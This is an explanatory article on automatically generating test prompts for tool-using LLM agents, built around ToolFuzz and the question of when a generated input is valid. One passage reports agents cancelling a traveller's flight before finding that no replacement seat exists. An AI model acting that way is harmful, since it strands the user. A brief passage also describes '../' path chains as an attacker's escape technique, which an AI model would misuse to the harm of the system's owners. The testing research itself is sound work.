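# Generating test inputs for LLM agents, and whether those inputs are valid

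## What does it mean to test an LLM agent with generated inputs?

An LLM agent is a language model that carries out requests by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a file system. Testing an agent with generated inputs means having a program write the requests, running the agent on them and looking for runs that go wrong. Software engineers have tested ordinary programs this way for decades. The method suits agents less well because they take requests in natural language, and a program can generate many requests that no user would send.

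The reasons to automate testing are mostly practical. Agents act for people with little or no supervision, and Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* that the usual way of checking them, the acceptance test, does not scale. In an acceptance test, someone gives the agent a task and judges whether the user got what they wanted, without examining the agent's internal workings. Such tests are easy to write, but they are slow to run and judge, and a failure gives little clue to its cause.

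### The agent loop

A map-search tool in *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) shows how an agent works and how it breaks. A tool's developer supplies its code and its documentation, a short text on what the tool does and what arguments it takes. The map tool takes one argument, a string named "query". According to its documentation, it locates places by name and handles simple queries such as libraries in San Francisco.

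A run starts when a user sends a request, such as to find a library in San Francisco. The agent software puts the request into the model's context together with the documentation of every available tool. The model writes a call to one of the tools, in this case the map tool, with the query "libraries in San Francisco". The software executes the call and adds the tool's output to the context. The model reads the output and either makes another call or answers the user.

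The model never sees the code. It has to choose tools and fill in arguments from the documentation alone, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. The map tool's code contains an assertion (a check that stops the program if it fails) that the query must be shorter than 100 characters, but the documentation doesn't mention this limit. "Libraries in San Francisco" has 26 characters and passes. If the user is more specific, the model might pass on "quiet public libraries with step-free access and late opening hours near the Ferry Building in San Francisco". This request is reasonable, but it is 108 characters long, so the tool stops with an error.

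The limit applies to the query that the model writes, so a long user request causes no problem if the model shortens it to five words. A tester who works through the agent controls only the request, and has to find one that still produces a bad argument after the model rephrases it.

### Runtime failures and correctness failures

The map tool's crash is a runtime failure, in which a tool call ends in an error. In a correctness failure, the run ends without an error but the result is wrong. Milev and colleagues give an example using the PubMed tool in LangChain, a widely used library for building agents. The tool searches PubMed, a biomedical database. They asked an agent for cancer papers from 2020 that use RNA technology. The agent sent the query "cancer RNA technology 2020", and the tool returned a paper from September 2024. PubMed has a special syntax for publication dates, which the tool's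 documentation did not mention. A user would have had to check the paper's date to notice the mistake.

Huang (2026), in *SPRING-5*, measured how often agents fail silently, meaning that they give a wrong answer without a rejected call, a refusal or a retry. He built twenty tools, planted one defect in the documentation of each, and ran two models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family on them. With the weaker model, 857 of 1,597 wrong answers (54%) were silent, and with the stronger one, 153 of 303 (50%) were. Huang chose the defects partly because they looked likely to cause silent failures, so the share among ordinary tools could be a good deal lower. His guesses about which tools would fail silently were often wrong, though. With the weaker model, six tools that he expected to fail silently mostly did not, and four others did. A tester who only searches the logs for errors will miss an unknown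 but probably large share of the failures.

### How tool documentation goes wrong

Milev and colleagues trace both sorts of failure to documentation that is under-specified, over-specified or ill-specified.

Under-specified documentation leaves out something the model needs, such as the map tool's limit. A mail-search tool that Milev and colleagues wrote for their tests has the same problem. Its label field accepts only six values, such as INBOX or SPAM, but the documentation describes the field only as the label assigned to the email. The tool fails when a user asks for tax mail with the label "finance".

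Over-specified documentation describes a tool too narrowly, so the model does not recognise when the tool applies. The same paper includes a summarising tool whose documentation covers only fairy tales and lists Hansel and Gretel, Snow White and a few more. If a user pastes in a page of Winnie-the-Pooh and asks for a shorter version, the model may not call the tool.

A tool's documentation can be wrong. Shi and colleagues found a published tool that was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates.

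These labels are applied loosely in practice. One of the test tools in Milev and colleagues filters clothes, but the description of its "colors" field reads "The email of the user who sent the email", presumably pasted by mistake from the mail tool. They classify it as under-specified, though it is clearly a mismatch. The most common mismatch that Shi and colleagues found, at 35% of their cases, is the "overclaimed" tool, whose description covers more than the code can do. Because that description is false, the tool belongs with the ill-specified ones, even though its name resembles another label.

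How much this matters depends on how common bad documentation is. The best recent counts come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which programs called servers offer tools to agents. Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers and found that the description didn't match the code in 9.93% of them; another 11.3% had no description. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools and found at least one defect in 97.1%. This figure is much higher because it counts a different kind of defect. Hasan and colleagues had language models score each description on six points, including a clear purpose, stated limitations and worked examples, and counted any low score as a defect. A missing example isn't really a bug, so the 97.1% reflects style more than how many tools will fail.

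The map tool's undocumented limit is an artificial example, but developers often leave such rules out of the documentation. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, sorted the original descriptions of 4,585 tools by content. Fewer than 12% covered any one of the five kinds of information they looked for, which included limits on parameters. The same omission is common in ordinary software. Huang cites a 2020 study by Zhong and colleagues of 5,334 parameters that carry some rule, in nine software libraries. For 86.2% of those parameters, the rule was only in the code.

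One sentence in an agent's input can greatly change its performance. The customer service benchmark τ-bench includes a tool for looking up orders, with a warning that order numbers begin with "#". Huang deleted the warning and its example and changed nothing else. The agent went from using the ideal number of calls to using 17.4 times as many, with each wrong answer counted as the full limit of 25 calls.

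### Test inputs, generators and oracles

A test input is whatever the tester supplies to provoke behaviour. It is usually a user request, or test prompt, but it can include a starting state, such as a folder full of files, or a falsified response from a tool. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses falsified responses. In one test, an agent tries to change a flight reservation. The testers block the change but have the tool report success, then check whether the agent tells the customer that the reservation was changed.

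A generator is a program that produces test inputs. The simplest generator is a language model instructed to write prompts that will break a given tool. A targeted generator also uses other information, such as earlier runs of the tool or a planned sequence of calls.

A generator can't identify failures on its own. It needs an oracle to decide whether the agent's behaviour was wrong, and the oracle may be a fixed rule, a program or another language model. This division predates agents. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) describes several systems in which a language model writes programs to test software libraries, and these systems also detect anomalies by running the programs and using a separate failure detector.

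Runtime failures are easy to detect, because the oracle only has to check whether the tool raised an error. Correctness failures are much harder. When a generator makes up a question about libraries in San Francisco, nobody has written down the right answer, so the oracle has to judge the response without it.

### Why random strings do not suit agents

Fuzzing means running software on large numbers of automatically produced inputs to find those that break it. A classic fuzzer such as American Fuzzy Lop takes a few sample inputs, changes their bytes, and keeps the variants that reach new parts of the code. This works very well on a program that opens image files, for example, because a file can contain any string of bytes, including garbage sent on purpose by an attacker, so a crash on such input is a real bug.

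Milev and colleagues ran American Fuzzy Lop on an agent tool for several hours and got no realistic test case. They report the trial in one sentence, without settings or counts, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the result is what one would expect. If a random string goes to the agent, the model reads it first and may well ask the user what they meant, in which case the tool never runs. If the string goes straight to the tool, the fuzzer will soon produce one with more than 100 characters and crash it. The crash shows the developer that the limit exists, but not what a person might type that would lead a model to exceed it. Fuzzing through an agent is also slow, because a fuzzer relies on enormous numbers of quick trials and each trial requires at least one call to a language model. Milev and colleagues therefore fuzz only the tool's arguments and have a language model write a request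 around each argument that causes an error.

### When a reported failure misleads

Suppose an oracle flags 50 runs as correctness failures. A person goes through them and finds that the agent was wrong in 30 and right in the other 20. The 30 are true positives (TP) and the 20 are false positives (FP). The false discovery rate is the share of reported failures that are not failures:

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TP} = \frac{20}{20 + 30} = 40\%$$

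This differs from the false positive rate, which divides the false alarms by all the runs in which the agent was right. With 2,000 such runs, the same oracle would have a false positive rate of 20 in 2,000, or 1%. A developer with 50 reports to work through cares more about the 40%, which is the share of those reports that are false alarms.

The false discovery rate is calculated only from the runs that the oracle flags, so an oracle that correctly flags only one run has a rate of zero even if it missed hundreds of failures. Kohl and colleagues repeat the old rule that testing can show the presence of errors but never their absence, and this rule also holds for agents.

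A false positive is the oracle's mistake, and a better oracle can fix it. But a report can also mislead when the oracle is right, if the input is unrealistic. Suppose a request to the map tool is the word "library" repeated four hundred times. If the model passes it on, the tool crashes, and the crash is a true positive. Milev and colleagues can fairly write that their detection of runtime failures has no false positives, because the errors it reports did occur. But the input is degenerate, and no user will send it. A readable request can be just as useless if it lies outside anything the agent's users would ask, such as a request for the nearest Hogwarts.

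The false discovery rate does not measure any of this. Milev and colleagues checked their reported correctness failures by hand, judging whether the agent's response matched the query. A wrong answer to an absurd question therefore counts as a true positive, and a generator could have a false discovery rate of zero with prompts that nobody will ever type.

Whether an input was worth testing also depends on what the tester wants to conclude. Four hundred repetitions of "library" are decent evidence that the documentation omits a limit, but they don't show that users run into it. He et al. had the same problem with their falsified tool responses. In 44 of their runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. In 27 of those, the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the affected information, so only the other 17 could support a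 claim that agents trust a false response even when they have seen evidence against it.

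## When is a generated test input valid?

A test input is valid if a failure on it counts as evidence for the claim the tester wants to make. Researchers who test image classifiers faced the question of validity before LLM agents became common. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) explain that the question is harder for neural networks than for ordinary programs, which can check their own inputs. A square-root function, for instance, can raise an exception when it receives a negative number, but a network that names the animal in a picture will return the name of an animal even if the picture shows a car. Riccio and Tonella therefore count an input as valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the network's domain. By this standard, the picture of a car is invalid, but a crudely edited picture of a dog is valid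 as long as people can see that it is a dog, however unrealistic it looks.

An agent combines the two cases. Its model accepts any text, as the network accepts any picture, but the tools behind the model have preconditions, as the square-root function does. If testers discarded every input that breaks a precondition, they would lose the tests they most need. The long request for a quiet library with step-free access would count as invalid because it exceeds the map tool's undocumented limit, even though the resulting crash is the kind of fault testers are looking for. The tester therefore has to judge validity by the user's request rather than by the argument the model writes for the tool.

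### Four requirements

The validity of a request depends on whether it is well formed, makes sense for the tool and its data, resembles what users send, and has a right answer that the tester knows and can still rely on after any rewording. A request can meet any one of these four conditions and fail another.

A request is well formed if a reader can tell what the sender wants, even if it is misspelled or untidy. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes real requests as messy, with tasks, clarifications and casual conversation mixed together and the user's intention spread over several turns. A filter that accepted only clean, complete instructions would remove many real requests along with the unintelligible inputs.

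A well-formed request can still make no sense. In *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents through Synthesized User Inputs*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2024) built PDoctor, which generates requests that list several tasks and rules about their order. A small formal language keeps the text well formed, but it would still allow a request that requires task A before task B and also B before A. PDoctor therefore uses a constraint solver (a program that looks for a solution to a set of conditions) to make sure that some order of tasks satisfies the whole request. When a request is for a tool that looks things up, it also makes sense only if the data could contain an answer.

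PDoctor's requests are readable and solvable, and the tester knows which plans are correct. But the requests may not resemble what users send, since few people give an assistant paragraphs of ordering rules. Ji and colleagues say valid queries help them understand planning in a real-world setting, but neither the formal language nor the solver ensures that a request is realistic.

Realism is the hardest of the four to check, because it depends on facts about users. Generators often ask a language model to imagine those users. For example, ToolFuzz, a generator by Milev and colleagues, starts its prompt by telling the model to imagine being a user of an AI agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human ones on the retail tasks of τ-bench. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played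 the user, and the simulated users exposed different failures from the human ones. Those simulations were whole conversations, so the problem may be smaller for single prompts.

Logs of real conversations are a better starting point, though they don't remove the problem. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) bases its benchmark on seven kinds of awkward user behaviour from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. All 19 models tested did worse with such users than with ideal ones. But a language model helped write the test messages, so they may lack some of the oddities of real users' messages.

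The requirement of a known answer matters most for correctness failures. ToolFuzz looks for these by sending the agent several wordings of one request and checking whether the results agree, so the wordings have to mean the same thing. Some of the examples that Milev and colleagues give the model to imitate differ in meaning. For a request about the latest news in some field, they treat "cinema", "hollywood", "kino", "movies" and "show business" as interchangeable, but an agent could correctly return different news for Hollywood and for cinema.

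Another of their examples is a question about the road distance between Sofia and Zurich, worded in four ways, one of which shortens the cities to "SF" and "ZH". The sample answer to that version is for San Francisco instead of Sofia and gives a distance of more than 9,500 kilometres, while the other three give about 1,450. All four questions are readable and suit a route-finding tool, but the abbreviation changed the meaning of one. Riccio and Tonella found a similar problem with images. Generators that make small changes to a labelled picture rely on the label still being correct, and sometimes it isn't.

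A tester can detect a crash without knowing the expected output, but still has to know whether an error was the wrong outcome. For example, an error message is the right result when a user asks for a file that doesn't exist.

### Prompts that fail one requirement and meet another

Milev and colleagues compared ToolFuzz with simple generators built on GPT-4o. They give ten of the simple generators' prompts as bad examples, classing two as degenerate and eight as out of distribution. Five of the ten illustrate different ways a prompt can fail.

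| Prompt | Well formed? | Makes sense for the tool and its data? | Would users send it? | Does the tester know the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A path made of dozens of "../" | No, it has no instruction | Yes, the path is legal | Only attackers | No |
| A folder name that repeats "frontend" | Barely | No, there is no such folder | No | Yes, an error message |
| The nearest Hogwarts | Yes | In some places | Occasionally | Only if the user's meaning is clear |
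| The latest Italian recipes on arXiv | Yes | Just about | Rarely | No, it changes with new papers |
| The population of New York, from a map tool | Yes | Depends on the tool's code | Yes | Only if the user means the city or the state |

The first path starts at /home/user, and each "../" after that means "go up one folder". Two steps lead to the top of the file system, and on Linux any further steps stay there, so the path is legal despite its length. But it comes with no instruction to list, read or delete what the agent finds. Ordinary users don't send such strings, but a chain of "../" is a standard way for attackers to get out of the folder to which a program should confine them. An attacker who doesn't know how deep that folder is will add more steps than necessary. The path would be a reasonable security test if it came with an instruction.

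The "frontend" prompt asks for a file search in a folder whose name begins /var/lib/dpkg/lock-frontend and then repeats "frontend" over and over. The beginning is the name of a real file on Ubuntu and Debian Linux. It appears in a common error message when two programs try to install software at once, and users paste that message into requests for help. The model seems to have started with the real name and then got stuck repeating its last word. If the repetition were removed, the prompt would usefully test what the agent does when a user gives it a file in place of a folder. As written, the prompt names a folder that doesn't exist, so the tool is working properly when it returns an error, and a tester would be wrong to count that error as a failure.

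A request for the nearest Hogwarts can be a valid test input even though it sounds absurd, because Universal's theme parks in Florida, California, Japan and Beijing each have a Hogwarts Castle. A family on holiday in Orlando could easily type this and want directions to the park. From someone in Zurich, it is more likely to be a joke or a test of the agent. Classifying the prompt therefore requires knowing who the users are and where they are. The same list includes a request for the nearest alien spaceship, which is much harder to justify as valid.

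The recipe prompt asks for the latest recipes in Italian cuisine on arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. Few users will ask for recipes there, but the prompt does have an answer in the tool's data. In January 2025, two months before ToolFuzz appeared, the physicists Bartolucci, Busiello and colleagues (2025) posted *Phase behavior of Cacio e Pepe sauce*, a paper about the cheese sauce for a Roman pasta dish. They heated mixtures of pecorino, water and starch, found that the sauce forms large clumps when the starch is below 1% of the weight of the cheese, and ended with an optimised recipe. An agent that replied that arXiv has no Italian recipes would therefore have been wrong.

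The population of New York is the most ordinary of the five questions. It is probably on the list because a map tool finds places, not statistics, but the map data may include the figure. OpenStreetMap is a public map maintained by volunteers, who can attach an approximate population to any place (OpenStreetMap Wiki, *Key:population*). Its search service returns such details only if the caller turns on the "extratags" option, which is off by default, according to OpenStreetMap's documentation. A single setting in the tool's code could therefore be what prevents the agent from answering. A user knows nothing about that setting, and may not even know that the agent has only a map to work with. The question also needs to specify the city or the state before anyone can mark the answer, because the city has more than 8 million inhabitants and the state about 20 million.

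### Inconsistent labels in ToolFuzz

Milev and colleagues are inconsistent about which prompts are good. They treat a search for Italian food on arXiv as a sign that the tool's documentation is poor, but when they criticise the simple generators, they list a nearly identical search for Italian recipes as out of distribution. If the first search exposes a fault in the documentation, the second does too, and it should count in the simple generators' favour.

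This test input may not reveal a fault. The tool's documentation lists eight fields it is useful for, including physics, mathematics and computer science, but not cooking. A model that searches there for food anyway may be following the user, who named the archive. A developer could add a sentence telling the model to object, but whether that would improve the tool is a matter of taste.

A second pair of examples is just as hard to reconcile. The list of bad prompts includes a request for the nearest black hole, yet an illustration of ToolFuzz's own method uses a request for a hospital in the Andromeda Galaxy. Both ask a map tool to find something in outer space, and the black hole request is, if anything, the better one, because astronomers can answer it.

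In one of their additional experiments, Milev and colleagues deliberately used mismatched requests. They grouped tools by subject and gave agents prompts generated for a different group, to see whether broad documentation would lead the model to call a tool that the prompt wasn't meant for. This happened with 492 prompts, across 53 tools. A request asking a map tool for the population of New York would have suited that experiment.

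Ten selected examples can't show how often ToolFuzz or the simple generators produce nonsense, so they don't establish that ToolFuzz's prompts are as bad as the others. There was also little in the simple generators' instruction to encourage realism, because it calls for prompts that will make the tool crash and doesn't mention what users want. One of the two examples in that instruction does show that a prompt can be both extreme and natural. For a tool that divides numbers, the example is a request from a person with no friends left who wonders how to share some apples evenly among them. The request is intelligible, but it gives the tool a division by zero.

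### Validity depends on the claim

The labels conflict because a prompt can be a good test of one claim and a poor test of another. Educational testing has long treated validity this way. The psychologist Samuel Messick held that people should validate the inferences they draw from a test score, not the test itself, and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies this view to the scoring of computer-generated text. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also assesses validity relative to the claim being tested. Its criteria include whether an evaluation measures the property it is meant to measure (construct validity) and whether the result carries over to other settings (external validity).

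Suppose an agent in Zurich invents a street address for Hogwarts. This is good evidence that the agent sometimes makes up places, so the test has construct validity for that claim. The invented address is poor evidence that the agent gives tourists wrong addresses, so a tester who claims this would need to show that the agent also invents addresses when people ask about real hotels and museums.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, use a related term, "task validity", for agent benchmarks. A task is valid in this sense when an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the capability that the benchmark is meant to measure. A task breaks this condition if it is impossible, so that even a capable agent fails, or if it has a shortcut that lets an incapable agent succeed. The researchers found problems with task validity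 in seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed. In the airline part of τ-bench, some tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. A dummy agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

Task validity overlaps with two of the four requirements, since a valid task must make sense for the tools and have a right outcome. Zhu and colleagues treat the marking separately, under "outcome validity", which requires that a pass means success. Neither term requires the task to resemble what users send. A set of questions about fictional places could have perfect task validity as a measure of whether agents recognise fiction, even if no user ever asked one. Like the validity of a test input, task validity is relative to a claim, because you have to name the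 capability being measured before you can judge it.

For tests of AI-written code, their checklist also recommends inputs that affect the output, a condition that generated prompts often fail. Their example is ReLU, a function that returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A broken version that always returns zero will pass a million tests with negative numbers. Prompts about alien spaceships have the same weakness, because even an agent with a broken map tool will correctly report that it found none.

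### The case for unusual inputs

Testing some claims requires strange inputs. If a developer says that a tool never crashes, a single crash disproves it, however odd the input. Security claims are similar because an attacker chooses the input, so it doesn't matter how rarely other people send it. For images, Riccio and Tonella distinguish security testing from testing whether the system does its normal job. Some generators alter pixels so slightly that people barely notice, and cameras seldom produce such changes by accident, so these images are more relevant to security testing.

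Rare requests also matter when mistakes are serious. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some agents cancelled the flight before finding that no suitable seat was available, which left the traveller without a flight. If one request in 10,000 ended this way, an agent that handles a million requests a month would strand 100 people a month. A tester who sampled a few hundred typical requests would probably miss this failure.

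A request that the agent can't fulfil is also a valid test if the claim is that the agent knows when to stop. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a widely used benchmark of tool calls, includes such tests. In one, the user wants the area of a triangle and the only tool calculates body mass index. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) automatically produced 1,036 impossible tasks by taking tasks that three models had solved and removing the tools that every successful run had used. They then told nine models to decide, before starting each task, whether it was feasible. The best, GPT-5.5, wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the worst with 73.9%.

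Tasks meant to be impossible need checking too. A task may not require a tool even if three models all used it. Human checkers confirmed that about 94% of a sample of 283 tasks were impossible, so an agent may have been right to carry on with a few of the others. Several models also gave correct answers after losing the necessary tools, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that the models had overfitted to the original datasets.

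Liu and colleagues address a different weakness, that an agent can do well on impossible tasks by refusing everything. They pair each task the agent should decline with a nearly identical one it should carry out, changing only one thing in the request, the data or the tools. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random can't expect more than 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. The same design could turn some of the rejected ToolFuzz prompts into useful tests. If an agent finds the nearest library but invents an address for the nearest Hogwarts, a broken map tool probably isn't the cause.

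### The case against

Unusual inputs are weak evidence of how an agent performs in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues avoided overlong, broken or confusing requests because these can prevent the model from producing meaningful output. They wanted to study planning, and an agent given a garbled request may fail to understand it before making any plan. Such a failure is real, but it isn't evidence that the agent plans badly.

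The number of failures a generator finds on unusual inputs doesn't show how often users run into them, which requires separate evidence. A generator that searches for failures might find a thousand prompts that trigger a problem real users hit once a year, or three prompts that trigger problems for every tenth user. Also, if a developer adds a warning to the documentation for every strange prompt, the model has to read all the warnings on every request, even when the user only wants a library.

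For a developer who wants to know whether an agent works for its users, realism should therefore be a requirement for test inputs. Strange prompts belong in a separate set of tests, with the claim each one is meant to support written next to it. The recipe prompt could then stay in a test of whether the agent recognises what the arXiv tool is for, but it would be excluded from any estimate of how often researchers get bad search results.

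## How do generators find prompts that crash a tool?

The quickest way to get prompts that crash a tool is to ask a language model for them. A slower way is to first find arguments that break the tool, then look for a request that leads an agent to use one of them. Milev and colleagues tried both methods, and their map tool shows why the two produce different prompts.

### Asking a model for crashes

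The two simple generators in Milev and colleagues differ only in the information they give GPT-4o. The version they call gray-box provides the tool's name and documentation, and the white-box version adds the source code. Both terms come from ordinary fuzzing, where a white-box fuzzer uses the source code, a black-box fuzzer has access only to inputs and outputs, and a gray-box fuzzer is somewhere in between.

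Both versions give the model the same instruction, to write prompts that will make the tool crash. The model must write each prompt in full, not as code such as "a" + "b" that someone would have to run first.

An absurd prompt satisfies this instruction as well as a natural one. If the model has only the map tool's documentation, which doesn't mention the 100-character limit, it has to guess what might crash the tool. Places that don't exist are an obvious guess, which may be how Hogwarts and the alien spaceship got into the results. But they are unlikely to cause a crash, because a search that finds nothing usually returns an empty list, not an error.

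A very long request is a better guess, but it is harder to generate. The easiest way to specify 10,000 letters is an expression such as "a" * 10000, and the ban on code suggests that GPT-4o had been writing such expressions. Under the ban, the model has to write out the whole string, and language models easily get stuck in a loop when they do that. The folder name that repeats "frontend" and the path made of dozens of "../" both look like results of this looping.

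White-box prompting gives the model the tool's source code, which removes some of the guesswork. The model can see a length check, for example, and write an input that violates it. This did well on the test tools that Milev and colleagues wrote, but by their description three of these tools contain only argument checks, so the code shows almost directly which arguments will fail. Many published tools do little more than pass the argument to a web service, so the check that rejects it may be on someone else's server, where the model can't read it.

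Reading the code doesn't make the prompts more realistic either. Once the model has the limit from the code, a hundred letter a's will crash the tool just as a request for a quiet library with step-free access would.

Milev and colleagues also wrote breaking prompts by hand for some of their tools, and these are much closer to what a developer needs. The one for the clothing filter asks for shoes in size 23 costing between 100 and 250 dollars. It probably breaks the tool because it omits the designer, colour, pattern and collection, all of which the tool requires. Nothing in the request is extreme, and to find it a tester has to consider what customers leave out. Asking for crashes is unlikely to produce such a prompt, and so is using a fuzzer that fills in every field.

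### Breaking the tool on its own

ToolFuzz first uses a fuzzer to call the tool directly, without an agent, and collects the arguments that cause errors. These calls take little compute, but an argument that fails in the first few lines of the tool's code doesn't test the rest. Fuzzers for ordinary programs have long had the same difficulty, because a random input usually fails in the part of the program that reads the input.

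Besides the length limit, the code that Milev and colleagues print for the map tool requires the argument to begin with the text "query: ". The code splits the argument at that text and takes whatever follows, and Python raises an error if the text is missing. A random string of fewer than 100 characters would almost always cause this error and keep the fuzzer from reaching the lines below.

Most LangChain tools take a single string, and the type alone doesn't specify the format a generator should use. ToolFuzz learns the format through taint analysis, which follows a value through a program to see what happens to it. The Fuzzing Book's *Tracking Information Flow* describes how to do this in Python by replacing ordinary strings with objects that carry a label recording where the text came from. ToolFuzz uses such objects to detect operations such as splitting a string or reading it as JSON.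 When the map tool splits its argument at "query: ", the fuzzer can include that text in later arguments.

The tracing works only inside the tool's own code. The PubMed tool's code, for instance, needn't contain any trace of PubMed's date syntax.

Once ToolFuzz has the format, it fills in realistic values. In the experiments, these came from Faker, a Python library that generates fake names, addresses and similar data. ToolFuzz then runs the tool and keeps the arguments that break it. For the map tool, these are the arguments that exceed the length limit.

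This step produces well-formed arguments whose parts look like real data, but an argument as a whole can still be strange. In Milev and colleagues' example, the argument is a string of ten addresses, almost 400 characters long. Six look like street addresses, in places such as East Andrew, Idaho, which Faker put together from stock parts. The other four are American military or diplomatic mail addresses, one of them on a ship. These don't reveal where the recipient is, so no map search could find them. None of the ten is longer than about 50 characters, so the fuzzer had to join several to break the tool.

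A request with ten addresses is plausible, since a sales manager might paste in a list of customers and ask the agent to find them all on a map. The tool crashes because of the length, so ten real addresses would crash it too. This makes the prompt better evidence of a bug that users could trigger than its made-up addresses suggest. A long description of a library would be better evidence still, but Faker can't supply one because it can make up addresses but not a user's reasons for going somewhere.

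Some of the errors that a fuzzer finds are bugs in the tool's code, which no change to the documentation would fix. For example, the printed code for the map tool looks for words such as "supermarket" in a variable that the listing never defines, so it would crash on every well-formed query if run as printed. This is probably a slip in a simplified example, but a fuzzer would report a real bug of this kind immediately.

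A tester interested only in security could stop here. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tests tools directly, without a user request, and treats any argument that fits the tool's declared format as a valid test, because an attacker may be able to influence what the model writes. A developer who wants to know what ordinary users will run into needs a user request as well, and the rest of ToolFuzz's method tries to produce one.

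### The refusal check

The fuzzer doesn't use the documentation, so some of the arguments it finds will already be ruled out there. If the map tool's documentation gave the limit, an error on a 400-character argument would show only that the tool enforces it. ToolFuzz therefore gives the agent's model the documentation and asks it to call the tool with the exact argument that caused the error. If the model refuses, ToolFuzz drops the argument.

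The wording of the request works against this purpose. It is a one-line instruction to make the call, with no mention of whether the argument suits the tool, so the model may make the call even when the argument is unsuitable. Milev and colleagues don't report how often the model refused, so the check may have removed many bad arguments or hardly any.

Research suggests that models don't refuse unsuitable tools often enough for a filter to rely on them. In *T-Lens* (2026), the small model Gemma-3-4B was asked for a triangle's area with only a body-mass-index tool available, and it called the tool with the triangle's height as a person's height. Larger models do better, but according to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), top-tier models correctly declined to use irrelevant tools only 80.2% of the time on average, and the error rate among open-source models reached 37.5%.

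The kind of mismatch between the request and the tool also matters. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are more likely to call the wrong tool when details in the request fit its parameters. In one case, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the only tool checks games for the Nintendo Switch. The tool takes a title and a region, and the request contains both.

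They ran 5,050 cases of this sort on five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. When they paired requests with tools at random, no model made a call in more than 0.16% of cases. When details in the request matched the tool's parameters, the worst model made a call in 41.86% of cases. Adding tool parameters, each with a matching detail in the request, raised the highest rate to 90.44%. When they changed the tools so that one parameter no longer matched, the models made far fewer calls, which is good evidence that the match was a cause of the errors.

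This is a problem for the refusal check, because ToolFuzz builds its arguments to fit the tool's format, and that is when refusals are least likely. The comparison isn't exact, since Liu and colleagues used small models with their reasoning mode switched off, while ToolFuzz used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models Liu and colleagues tested also had a user's goal to compare with the tool, whereas the refusal check gives the model only an order, with no user or goal. I expect the lack of a goal to make refusals even rarer, though nobody seems to have measured it.

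The check can also remove good arguments. For example, one tool in the ToolFuzz experiments deletes files, and a cautious model might decline to delete a file for reasons unrelated to the documentation.

### Turning an argument into a request

A language model then writes a user request around each surviving argument. This time the instruction does mention a user. The model has to imagine being someone with an AI agent, read the tool's documentation, and write prompts that will make the agent call the tool with one of the given arguments. The instruction ends by urging the model to use those arguments.

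These two demands conflict when the argument is something no user would think of. The model can't shorten the list of ten addresses without losing the error, so it only adds "Locate places at" in front. The result is a clear request that suits a map tool, but whether anyone would send it still depends on the fuzzer's output, which the model can do little to change.

A model may also ignore the argument. Milev and colleagues' other example of this method is the request for a hospital in the Andromeda Galaxy. The agent's query was far too short to break the length limit, and the tool reported no results and no error. A fuzzer looking for crashes seems unlikely to have produced that query, so the model probably invented the galaxy itself.

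The last step removes requests like that one. ToolFuzz sends each request to the agent and keeps it only if a tool call ends in an error. This is the most useful filter in the method because it shows that an agent can turn the request into a bad call. About 70% of the requests that ToolFuzz tried in its runtime experiments caused no error. An agent might sensibly shorten the query, look up the ten addresses one at a time or ask the user which address matters most, and a fuzzer that tested only the tool would have missed these responses.

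ToolFuzz keeps every request that leads to an error, even if the request did not cause it. A web service can be down, or it can reject requests from a tester who sends too many in a short time. HTTP errors, which come from web services, appeared in more LangChain tools than any other type of error ToolFuzz found. Some of these must be due to bad arguments, but a tester would have to repeat the requests at another time to know how many.

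ToolFuzz relies on telling the model to imagine a user to make requests realistic, and it doesn't check whether a user would send them. The format and the Faker values help to make a request well formed, the refusal check is meant to make it suit the documentation, and the run through the agent confirms that it causes an error. Even so, the simple generators have fewer safeguards, and ToolFuzz found about as many distinct errors as they did from far fewer prompts.

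### When the agent recovers from an error

An agent can recover from a failed tool call. The map tool's error message gives the 100-character limit, so a model that reads it can shorten the query and try again. The user might notice only a short delay. In the example from Milev and colleagues, however, the agent passed the error on to the user as its answer.

Some of the test tools (the clothing filter, the mail search and the fairy-tale summariser) use a LangChain setting that sends the tool's output straight to the user and ends the run, so the agent has no chance to recover from a failure. This makes failures easy to record, but a developer who lets the model read the output would probably see fewer of them.

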